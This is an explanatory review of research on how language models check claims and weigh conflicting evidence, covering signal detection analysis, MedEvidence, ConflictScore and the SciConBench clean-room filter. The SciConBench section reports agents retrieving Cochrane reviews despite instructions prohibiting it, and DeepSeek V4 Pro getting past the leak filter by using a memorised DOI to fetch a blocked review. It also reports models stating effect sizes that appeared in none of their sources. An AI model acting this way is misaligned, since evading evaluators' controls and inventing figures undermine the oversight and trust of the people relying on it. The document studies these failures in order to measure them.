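Two smaller experiments tested other explanations. Partly false claims tend to be longer, so Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset to be longer and more formal. The models rejected them about as often as before. Having Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrase GPT-5-mini's claims also made no consistent difference, though a test with 50 claims per dataset could detect only a large effect.

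The problem also occurs with real misinformation, not only with deliberately constructed claims. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) examined false claims that misrepresent a scientific paper. Language models judged more of these claims to be true when given passages from the misrepresented paper than when given no evidence.

### Finding facts and combining them

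A model might accept a partly false claim because it overlooked a fact or because it failed to put the facts together. To find out which, Liu and colleagues gave the models progressively more of each graph. In the migraine example, the extra help might look like this:

| What the model receives with the source | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | |
| Observations | "At week 24, patients on the drug had 8 migraine days a month" |
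| Observations and context | "At week 24, both groups had 8 migraine days a month" |
| The full graph | "The drug's advantage did not last to week 24" |

The observations alone did not consistently improve performance. Adding the context statements helped on all three datasets. With the full graph, the models rejected nearly all the partly false claims on clinical trials and tables. On charts, the full graph only restored their original performance, perhaps because written descriptions interfere with reading an image.

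Liu and colleagues infer that the models have the facts but can't combine them. The results make a retrieval problem unlikely, but the context statements also draw attention to the part of the claim that is wrong. A model that could have compared the two groups at week 24, but didn't, would improve in the same way.

A better way to tell these apart is to ask for the missing step directly. One version of the next experiment prompted the model to break the claim into its smallest parts and check each one. If the only problem were that the model didn't check every part, this prompt should have fixed it.

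### Moving along one curve

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts, ranging from lenient to strict. In the most lenient, they told it to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted some part of it. In the strictest, they told it to list the claim's parts and reject the claim if any part lacked support. With stricter prompts, it rejected more partly false claims but also more true ones. Even with the strictest prompt, it rejected fewer partly false claims than ordinary false ones.

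A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this kind of trade-off by plotting the share of true claims a checker accepts against the share of false claims it accepts. Making a checker stricter or more lenient, without changing how well it tells true claims from false ones, moves it along its curve. A checker that tells them apart better has a higher curve, so it accepts more true claims for the same share of false ones.

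Gemini 3.0 Flash's results under the five prompts lay along a smooth curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's result with the ordinary prompt fell on the same curve. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model families have the same underlying ability, and that the gap between them comes from different thresholds for accepting a claim.

Signal detection theory provides a way to check this with the published results. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, *d*′, and for the criterion, *c*, which is the threshold:

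$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

Here *H* is the share of true claims accepted and *F* is the share of false claims accepted. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means the checker separates true from false claims better, and a higher *c* means it is stricter.

For Gemini 3.0 Flash on clinical trials, *H* is 86.1% and *F* is 26.1%, so *d*′ is 1.09 + 0.64, or about 1.7. The same calculation for four models, using their results on true and partly false claims, gives:

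| Model | True claims accepted, clinical trials | Partly false claims accepted, clinical trials | *d*′, clinical trials | *d*′, tables | *d*′, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 11.3% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 13.8% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 26.1% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 26.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The explanation fits the pair that Liu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash have nearly the same *d*′ on all three datasets, but Sonnet is stricter. It accepted far fewer partly false claims, but it also rejected about a quarter of the true claims on clinical trials and almost half of those on charts.

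Different thresholds for accepting claims don't explain the differences between models in general. Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted more true claims and fewer partly false ones than GPT-4o mini on every dataset, and changing the threshold alone can't do both. GPT-5.4 also did better than Sonnet on both measures on every dataset, though the differences are small enough that some could be due to chance.

Even for Sonnet and Gemini, equal ability is only a reasonable guess. With about 200 claims of each kind, each *d*′ has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.3, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. There is also only one point for Sonnet, and many curves can pass through it. Giving Sonnet the same five prompts would be a much better test.

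Another assumption is that a prompt changes only the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) supports this for a different decision, whether to refuse a harmful request. But in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, altered both sensitivity and threshold.

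Two models can also produce the same curve by different methods. Liu and colleagues used a language model to score how thoroughly written reasoning about clinical trials covered the parts of a claim. On partly false claims, Sonnet averaged 89.2 out of 100 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 84.9, so Sonnet may check more of each claim as well as being stricter. The scores are a rough guide because they agreed only moderately with a human reader's on a sample of 50.

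Attempts to fix the problem through training have so far had the same result as prompting. When Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on partly false claims, it mostly learned to reject more claims of every kind.

Being stricter can cause new errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained an even smaller model to verify claims and found that excessive caution caused 41.4% of its errors on SciFact. The model rejected one true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the abstract didn't mention the number of genomes. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted a verdict of "support" or "contradict" only when two models agreed on it, which lowered the macro-F1 of their best model from 0.79 to 0.74.

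Some systems' prompts already include the strict rule. The prompt in *SciLens* (2026), for example, allows a verdict of "supported" only if the evidence establishes every central part of the claim. A test has to report both how many true claims the system accepts and how many partly false ones it rejects to show whether such a rule improves checking or only makes the system reject more claims.

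## Weighing studies that disagree

A strict checker can reject a claim that the evidence doesn't fully support, but it still needs a way to handle sources that contradict each other. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of which source a language model's answer agrees with when two sources conflict.

### How relevance moved the answer

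Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides, kept a page only if two language models agreed on its answer, and cut it to the passage most similar to the question. They then gave a model the question with one passage for yes and one for no, and it had to answer from those texts alone.

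A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gives the passage's answer. For a passage *p* that supports yes on question *q*, it is:

$$\mathrm{WR}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|N_q|}\sum_{p'\in N_q}\mathbf{1}\left[f(p,p',q)=\text{yes}\right]$$

Here *N_q* is the set of passages that support "no", and *f* is the model's answer. The term in the sum is 1 if the model's answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A passage that wins against six of eight opponents has a win rate of 75%. Wan and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because models can favour the text that comes first or last.

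They then edited the passages that supported a yes answer and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added the words "Thanks for reading!" Edits that made a passage more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, including one that only added an opening line stating what question the text was about. Adding scientific references, or rewriting the passage to sound more objective or technical, made no difference or lowered the win rate.

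The result from adding an opening line is the strongest, because that line contains no evidence. Another relevance edit inserted a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, and a sensible reader might also follow the clearer text. The references were a poor sign of credibility in this test because a language model had added them under instructions not to change the content, so a tested model that ignored the references may have been right.

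All five models in the study date from 2023. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave the same passages to newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, but asked for short reports instead of yes-or-no answers, so their results don't show whether an opening line can still change an answer.

### A test that supplies the studies

Controversial questions have no agreed answer, so a win rate shows what sways a model but not whether the model was right. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses questions whose answers come from Cochrane reviews. Its dataset, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews and pairs each question with the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion.

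Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model chooses from five answers:

- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, if the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion
- insufficient data, if no study had the data for an analysis

Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The model reads each study's full text where the licence allows it, and the abstract otherwise. It doesn't have to search or pick out the eligible trials, so neither good retrieval nor a lucky keyword match can explain a correct answer.

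The first version of the paper covers 24 models. The conference version, by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), adds one more model and a comparison with clinicians. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, and GPT-4.1 followed with 60.4%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these two and nine other models, broken down by whether the model had abstracts, full texts or a mixture.

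| Model | Abstracts only | Full texts only | Mixture | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's output | 63.8 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.4 | 36.5 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.2 | 34.9 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
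| OpenAI o1 | 63.1 | 30.2 | 28.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 57.7 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B (medical) | 60.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 32.8 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 53.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |

The percentages are consistent with 250 scored questions (130, 63 and 57 in the three groups) rather than 284, and some of the totals in the last column are calculated from those groups. With 250 questions, each total is uncertain by about six points either way, so the order of the top four models could be due to chance.

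Three clinicians from outside the project averaged 71.7% on 20 questions each, with the same texts as the models and about ten minutes per question. That average is a better target for the models than 100%, but 20 questions are too few to show that the clinicians were better than DeepSeek V3.

### Three inconclusive trials and one conclusion

One question is whether more patients survive to leave hospital when untrained bystanders giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) only compress the chest, without pausing for rescue breaths. Three trials compared the two methods, and none found a significant difference.

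In the paper, the model answered "no difference" because survival was similar in all three trials. The reviewers pooled the trials and found that patients were 1.21 times as likely to survive with compressions alone. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.01 to 1.46. The whole range is above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference, so the accepted answer is "higher".

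Three inconclusive trials can give a conclusive result because pooling reduces uncertainty. Reviewers usually pool ratios as logarithms. The pooled result has a standard error of:

$$\frac{\ln 1.46-\ln 1.01}{2\times 1.96}\approx 0.094$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the trials were equally large and each found a ratio of 1.21. The standard error of a single trial would then be √3 times as large, or about 0.163, and its 95% interval would be:

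$$e^{\,\ln 1.21\,\pm\,1.96\times 0.163}\approx 0.88\ \text{to}\ 1.66$$

All three trials' estimates are in the same direction, but each trial alone is compatible with no difference. A reader can find the answer by comparing the numbers, but will miss it by relying on the abstracts, which all report "no difference". Even so, a lower limit of 1.01 is a narrow margin, and a cautious expert might call the effect uncertain.

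Counting verdicts works when the studies agree with the review. Another question is whether adding surgery to chemoradiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus raises the risk of dying from treatment. In one trial, 9.3% of the surgery group died from treatment, compared with 0.8% of the group without surgery. In the second trial, the rates were 12.8% and 3.5%. Of the 24 models, 21 answered correctly, which they could have done by repeating either abstract.

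To measure this effect, Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When all of these answers matched the review, the model got 92.5% of the questions right with all the studies together, compared with 41.2% when none matched. Part of this gap comes from the method, because on questions with only one study the model was answering almost the same prompt twice. Models also had difficulty when there was no disagreement between studies, since none reached 60% on the questions with a single study.

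### Reasoning, size and medical training

Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, but Llama 3.3 improved by almost nine points after training on R1's output. Asking models to think step by step made little difference. Size helped up to a point. Llama 3.1's score rose from 33.6% with 8 billion parameters to 54.8% with 70 billion, then fell to 49.2% with 405 billion.

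Polzak and colleagues also conclude that medical fine-tuning, which is further training on medical material, doesn't help and often does harm. But the results for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 70B, suggest that its medical training brought no gain and that its low total score came mostly from trouble with long documents and instructions. Both models scored 60.0% when they had only abstracts. With full texts, HuatuoGPT failed on nearly every question. It could take in only 16,000 tokens at once, compared with 131,000 for Llama 3.1, and it often didn't give its answer in the required form.

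The same caution applies to most of the table. On abstracts alone, all 11 models scored between 53% and 64%, so the large differences in the totals are little help in judging which model weighs evidence best. The scoring could also be harsh. DeepSeek V3 lost the mark for one correct answer because it had put the word "lower" in bold.

### Weak evidence and the answer "uncertain"

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of their evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, depending on the quality of the studies. The models were more accurate with each step up this scale. They did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely answered. These two findings overlap because most of the "uncertain effect" questions rest on very weak evidence.

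One such question asks whether testing schoolchildren daily, instead of isolating them for ten days, changes the rate of coronavirus infection. The only study found almost equal rates of infection with symptoms, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a meaningful rise or fall. DeepSeek V3 also overlooked that the question covered infections without symptoms. All 24 models got the question wrong, even with the full text available.

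DeepSeek V3 did better on a trial of feeding checks in 87 newborns, in which two babies in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. It noted the small sample and the few cases, and was the only one of the 24 models to answer "uncertain effect".

Prompting models to make such judgements did not solve the problem. The models had to summarise each study's design and population, grade the evidence, and then answer from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20 points. The summaries may have left out numbers that the model needed, so this result doesn't show that grading evidence is harmful.

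Newer models are better at appraising papers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 correctly classified the quality of the evidence in systematic reviews only 38.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4o mini. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 rated papers on microbes and cancer about as well as experts, and slightly more strictly, but missed contradictions and methodological problems that the experts found.

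### Unreliable and irrelevant text

Published studies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model responded to. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, changed one feature of the evidence at a time. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with the rules of Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how evidence should change a person's confidence. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rules include:

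$$\begin{aligned}P(H\mid E)&>P(H)&&\text{if } E \text{ supports } H\\P(H\mid E)&=P(H)&&\text{if } E \text{ is irrelevant}\end{aligned}$$

The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 school science questions. Its confidence is the probability that it stated for its own answer.

| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Sound explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
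| Sound explanation plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False sentences only | 87.5% | 67.5% |

An irrelevant explanation lowered confidence by about six points, when it should have had no effect. Text from the same field had a larger effect than text from an entirely different subject. Similarly, retrievers have trouble with passages that are on the right topic but irrelevant to the query.

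GPT-4o also adopted answers from people who admitted to guessing. This raised its accuracy by 15 points because the guesses in this test were always right, so a more sceptical model would have scored lower. The averages are also hard to interpret. If false sentences persuade the model to change its answer, its stated confidence refers to the new answer, so high confidence no longer means that it ignored the evidence.

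In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the right answer in the text and changed only signs of reliability, such as whether it came from a respected authority or an anonymous post. Models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, but their accuracy did not always rise too, and it was higher with the anonymous post than with the respected authority. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues asked models to rate a passage's credibility from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the passage's win rate. A model can therefore describe a source as reliable without giving it more influence over the answer.

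### Reporting both sides

When studies conflict and none is clearly better, a good answer may simply report the disagreement. *ConflictScore* is a measure of whether a written answer does this. A language model splits the answer into single claims and decides whether each source supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. One score, CS-C, is the share of claims that have sources on both sides. The other, CS-R, also takes account of how many sources are on each side. For *n* claims:

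$$\text{CS-R}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+|+|D_i^-|}$$

Here *D_i*⁺ is the set of sources that support claim *i*, and *D_i*⁻ is the set of sources that contradict it. Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. Suppose six trials find that aspirin prevents first heart attacks and four find that it doesn't. An answer that says only "aspirin prevents first heart attacks" would have a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.4. "Most trials found a benefit, but some did not" would score 0 on both, because partial support counts as support.

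Liu and colleagues applied these scores to reports on 100 of Wan and colleagues' controversial topics. This group is separate from the teams behind the novelty and claim-checking tests. GPT-5.4 Mini had a CS-C of 0.513, so about half of its claims had a source against them. Telling it to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered the score only to 0.504, and a much more detailed instruction lowered it to 0.502. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the detailed instruction.

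Some of this apparent lack of improvement may come from the scoring. A balanced report might state that one trial found a benefit and another found none. If the software splits that sentence into two claims, it can count each as one-sided. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason detailed instructions to name sources did not help.

The scores also treat every source as equally reliable. A system that rightly dismisses one badly run trial in favour of nine good ones scores worse than a system that presents the question as unsettled. *ConflictScore* therefore measures whether an answer mentions disagreement, which is useful to a reader, but not whether it weighs the studies.

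The difference matters when a system uses the scores to correct itself. Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims had sources on both sides and let them answer again. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 84.2% to 85.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 84.9% to 89.0%. But one model dropped a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore, where the law bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it. Several official-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal, and the model went with the larger number of sources.

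### When a model departs from the review

A low score on MedEvidence doesn't prove poor judgement, because each accepted answer is the conclusion of one team of reviewers. The three clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, and they sometimes rejected the accepted answer. On the CPR question, a different team could have given more weight to how close the lower limit was to 1.

Another problem is that when reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, annotators recorded the correct answer as "lower". Cochrane reviewers often use "may" when certainty is low, so a model that answered "uncertain effect" would be marked wrong for being careful. The finding that models lack scepticism rests on questions where the reviewers declined to draw a conclusion, and it would be more convincing if the scoring also gave some credit for caution on the other questions.

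A model can also work from more complete evidence than the reviewers had. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that repeated a set of Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. With the larger set, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. This is a good reason not to treat a published conclusion as permanently correct, though it can't explain errors on MedEvidence, where the models were given the same studies the reviewers used.

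Correct answers may also come from memory, because the reviews date from 2014 to 2024 and could have been in a model's training data. Polzak and colleagues tested this by asking five models the same questions without the studies. DeepSeek V3's score fell from 62.4% to 32.4%, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 56.4% to 42.8%. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, but it may account for a good part of some of them. The studies could also have helped a model recall its training data, because each came with its title and PubMed number.

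A more direct test would be to take two trials that disagree and swap their sizes and standard errors, leaving their findings unchanged. A model that weighs the trials should then move towards the other result, whereas one that has memorized the review, or counts the verdicts in the abstracts, should give the same answer as before.

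## Finding the published review instead of reaching its conclusion

MedEvidence gives models the studies they need, but a system that has to search for them may instead find the published review that contains the answer. Jung and colleagues measured how much this raises scores by running the same systems on questions from their benchmark, SciConBench, with and without access to those reviews.

### Questions that lead back to the review

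The benchmark pairs questions with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. Software adds newly published reviews every month, so the benchmark grew from 9,107 questions in January 2026 to 9,214 by October. GPT-5 makes each question by rewriting the review's stated objectives.

GPT-5 was told to make each question "Google-Proof" but also to keep the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes, and these aims conflict. For example, the objective of the review "Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer" is to assess the effects of that therapy in those patients. Any faithful question about it must contain most of the title, so searching for the question's words can easily lead to the review.

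Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found 92% faithful to the objectives. One of the questions that failed, about stem cell injections for knee arthritis, also asked how "a living systematic review approach" could keep the evidence current. That phrase would make the review even easier to find.

### What the filter blocks

Most of the systems had three tools: Google search, a search of open-access papers, and a browser. In the clean-room condition, software checks what each tool returns before the model receives it:

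1. It removes search results from Cochrane's own web addresses.
2. It removes search results with "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their titles.
3. It removes search results published after the review, because they may repeat its conclusion.
4. It blocks any page in the browser that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

Jung and colleagues checked 150 tool outputs by hand, half of which the filter had blocked and half of which it had allowed. Of the 75 blocked outputs, 70 would have leaked the answer, a precision of 0.93. The sample contained 72 leaks, so the filter's recall was 0.97. It caught every copy of the target reviews and missed only indirect leaks, such as news coverage of a review.

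The recall is probably lower in actual use, because the filter blocks far fewer than half of the pages that systems open. It blocked 6.1% of those opened by o3 deep research, a research agent from OpenAI. Out of 1,000 pages, it would block 61, and about 54 of those would be leaks. One of the 25 allowed pages in the sample was a leak, and at that rate the other 939 pages would include about 38 more. The filter would then catch 54 of 92 leaks, or 59%. This estimate depends on a single missed page, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even so, a clean-room score may still be partly due to the review.

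Earlier versions of a review can also get past the filter if Cochrane has since changed the title. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved a review that the filter should have blocked. It had memorised the review's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and used it in the browser to request the review from Europe PMC's database interface. Jung and colleagues have since closed this route, and they expect to keep changing the rules as agents find new shortcuts.

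### Scoring a paragraph by its facts

Each system writes a one-paragraph conclusion. GPT-5.1 splits the paragraph into single facts and adds the context a reader needs to understand each one alone. A smaller model then removes irrelevant and repeated facts.

Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, acts as the judge. For precision, it checks the system's facts against the review's abstract and plain-language summary. For recall, it checks the reviewers' facts, 10 or 11 on average, against the system's paragraph.

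To check the judge, two doctors labelled samples of about 120 facts for each measure. They agreed with each other 69% of the time for precision and 83% for recall, and the judge agreed with them 70% and 85% of the time. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but many of the labels are open to dispute. This matters less when comparing one system with and without the filter, because the same judge scores both.

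The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A true statement about one trial's dose lowers precision if the review's abstract leaves it out. GPT-5.1's paragraphs averaged about 50 facts, many more than the reviewers' conclusions contained, so low precision was likely even if most of those facts were true.

Jung and colleagues also scored the reviewers' own conclusions as if a system had written them. These got an F1 of 0.95, so the scoring gives a high mark to a matching text. There is no comparison with a second team of experts who read the same trials, so it is unknown whether their conclusions would score as high.

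### Scores with and without the review

The main experiment used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the eight original systems. Those systems couldn't have learned the reviews in training, though they could have learned an earlier version of an updated review. Jung and colleagues later added four open-weight models (the last four in the table), whose training cutoffs are not public.

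| System | F1 without search | F1 with open search | F1 in the clean room | Change due to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 | −0.170 |
| o4-mini deep research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 | −0.113 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 | −0.172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 | −0.085 |
| Sonar Deep Research | not tested | 0.351 | 0.237 | −0.115 |
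| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 | −0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 | −0.020 |
| DR Tulu | not tested | 0.175 | 0.145 | −0.030 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 | −0.149 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 | −0.120 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.389 | 0.248 | −0.141 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.311 | 0.338 | 0.308 | −0.030 |

Every system scored lower with the filter. The best one, o3 deep research, lost a third of its score. The largest loss, 0.172, was among Perplexity's Sonar models and is less reliable. These models use their own search engine, so Jung and colleagues could only set a latest publication date and block up to 20 addresses per question.

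Searching the literature without the filtered material gave little or no benefit to the seven models that also had a score from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory and 0.297 with the filtered search. The four open-weight models gained at most 0.022, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with the filtered search than with no search.

Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of open search came from retrieving the reviews. The small gain in the clean room could also mean that the models already knew the older trials, or an earlier version of the review, so searching gave them little new information. There are no scores for the deep research agents answering from memory, and these agents may make better use of trials.

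Newer models have made some progress. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues reported clean-room results for seven recent models on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Its advantage was in precision, where it scored 0.440 and no other model exceeded 0.329. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, 0.481, but the lowest precision, 0.264.

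These reviews differ from the original 268 but seem about as difficult. Kimi K3 scored 0.323 on them and 0.308 on a sample of 100 from the original set. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the earlier best score of 0.337 is therefore probably a real improvement. The newer results include only clean-room scores, so they don't show whether stronger models rely more or less on finding the review.

### How much of the drop the filter's mistakes could explain

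The filter also removes some legitimate material, and losing good evidence would lower a score too. We can estimate this effect for o3 deep research from how often the filter acted. In the clean room, the model made about 5.2 Google searches and opened 7.9 pages per question. The filter acted on 49.6% of the searches and 6.1% of the pages, or about 2.59 searches and 0.48 pages per question.

In the hand-checked sample, 8% of the blocked Google results and 12% of the blocked pages were harmless. If each filtered search lost one result, the filter wrongly removed about 0.27 items per question, or roughly one for every four questions. To explain the whole drop, each of those items would have to cost:

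$$\frac{0.170}{2.59\times 0.08+0.48\times 0.12}\approx 0.64$$

That is more than the agent's average score with open search. The filter could have removed several of a search's ten results, but even if it wrongly removed three, each removal would have to lower the score by 0.25 to explain the whole drop. The filter's known mistakes therefore probably explain only a small part of it.

A larger uncertainty is that some of the drop may come from losing independent systematic reviews rather than the target review. The browser filter blocks any page containing the word "Cochrane", and independent reviews often mention Cochrane's register of trials or its tool for rating bias. These reviews are legitimate evidence, but they also provide ready-made conclusions, so it is unclear whether they count as harmless. A drop from losing them would still mean that systems rely on other people's conclusions,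 though not that they copied the accepted answer.

The open-weight models that gained the most from open search also lost the most from filtering. Jung and colleagues take this as further evidence of leakage, but a model that used any kind of evidence well would show the same pattern if the filter removed some of it. A control condition that kept the target review and removed the same number of other results at random for each question would help separate the two explanations. If scores hardly changed, the target review and material derived from it would account for most of the original drop.

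The date rule is less of a concern. Reviewers finish searching well before they publish, so even a filtered system may find trials that they didn't have. For example, the review of insomnia treatment in cancer was published at the end of October 2025, but its search was done in April. A system that found an important trial from that summer might reasonably reach a different conclusion and lose points for it. But this could happen with or without the filter, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

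### Errors that remain when the review is available

If the systems had copied the reviews, their scores with open search should have been close to 0.95, but the best was 0.508. The scores may have been lower partly because the systems' instructions prohibited using Cochrane reviews. Jung and colleagues observed agents retrieving the reviews anyway, but other agents may have followed the instruction.

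Jung and colleagues found another possible reason in the logs. In 18 of 20 logs chosen at random, the model made errors in drawing its conclusion. Some models reported that a treatment worked when the evidence was very uncertain, even after retrieving the review that described it as uncertain. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Six of the 20 logs had errors in searching for or choosing sources, such as using older studies instead of newer and better ones.

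With only 20 logs, the true share with synthesis errors could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. A log with one overstatement also counts the same as a log with ten, so the count shows that such errors are common but not how serious they are.

Some apparent contradictions may be differences in scope. Asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3 deep research with open search cited two large trials and wrote that early open surgery did not significantly improve survival or recovery. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both could be true, because the agent described one kind of surgery and the reviewers covered clot removal more generally. The agent's answer would still mislead someone who wanted to know about surgery in general.

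Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three consumer tools without a filter. OpenEvidence, which is designed for clinicians, had an F1 of 0.522, compared with 0.384 for Google AI Overview and 0.361 for Google AI Mode. At least one fact contradicted the review in 50.8% of OpenEvidence's answers, 56.3% of AI Overview's and 59.0% of AI Mode's.

Those rates are high partly because the answers are long. OpenEvidence gave about 30 facts per answer, and the judge marked only 3.0% of all its facts as contradictions. Spread at random, these would affect about 60% of answers:

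$$1-0.97^{30}\approx 0.60$$

The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If it wrongly marked one fact in 100 as a contradiction, about a quarter of fully accurate 30-fact answers would appear to contradict the review.

Jung and colleagues infer that the Google tools' failures came from poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the reviews were available online. That is plausible, but the tools may not have opened those reviews.

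### When one page settles several clues

The same problem affects other search tasks. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it in questions used to train web search agents. Each question is a puzzle about people, places and organisations, with several clues and one correct answer, and is meant to make the agent find the evidence in many steps.

An agent may not need all the clues. Deng and colleagues call a set of clues *P* identifying if only the correct answer satisfies all of them. *Q*(*P*) is the smallest number of searches that can verify those clues. The cheapest route to the answer then has length:

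$$Q^{*}=\min_{P\ \text{identifying}}Q(P)\;\geq\;\min_{P\ \text{identifying}}\max\{M(P),D(P)\}$$

*M*(*P*) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the agent already knew what to search for. *D*(*P*) is the number of searches that must happen in sequence because each needs a name or fact from the one before. The minimum includes routes the writer never thought of, so if one search using the question's own words returns a page that verifies an identifying set of clues, *Q*\* is 1, even if the writer planned 20 steps.

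The intended task may involve finding and comparing dozens of trials, but one search can return a Cochrane review in which reviewers have already done this.

Deng and colleagues identify four risks and use different controls for each.

| Risk | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence co-coverage: one page supports several clues | One search result named a Samoan company, Grey Investment Group, and confirmed several clues about it | Take facts from different sources, and combine them into facts that no single page is likely to state |
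| Single-clue selectivity: one clue leaves few possible answers | Four clues described a year, but a clue about colour television was enough to suggest 1951 | Choose clues that are weak alone but identify the answer together |
| Exposed constants: the question contains a name, number or phrase to search for | The words "want to work, not protest" led straight to the union leader Jack Munro | Leave out names and blur exact values |
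| Prior-knowledge binding: the model thinks of the answer before finding evidence | A model proposed Cleopatra before its first search | Choose obscure subjects, and test each draft on a strong agent |

For example, their software might replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century". It might also find from separate pages that two artists performed at the same venue, and use that venue as a clue.

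A strong agent then tries each draft question. If the agent succeeds with too few searches (the threshold is 30), the software revises the question once. The software also revises questions that the agent can't solve, since these may be ambiguous.

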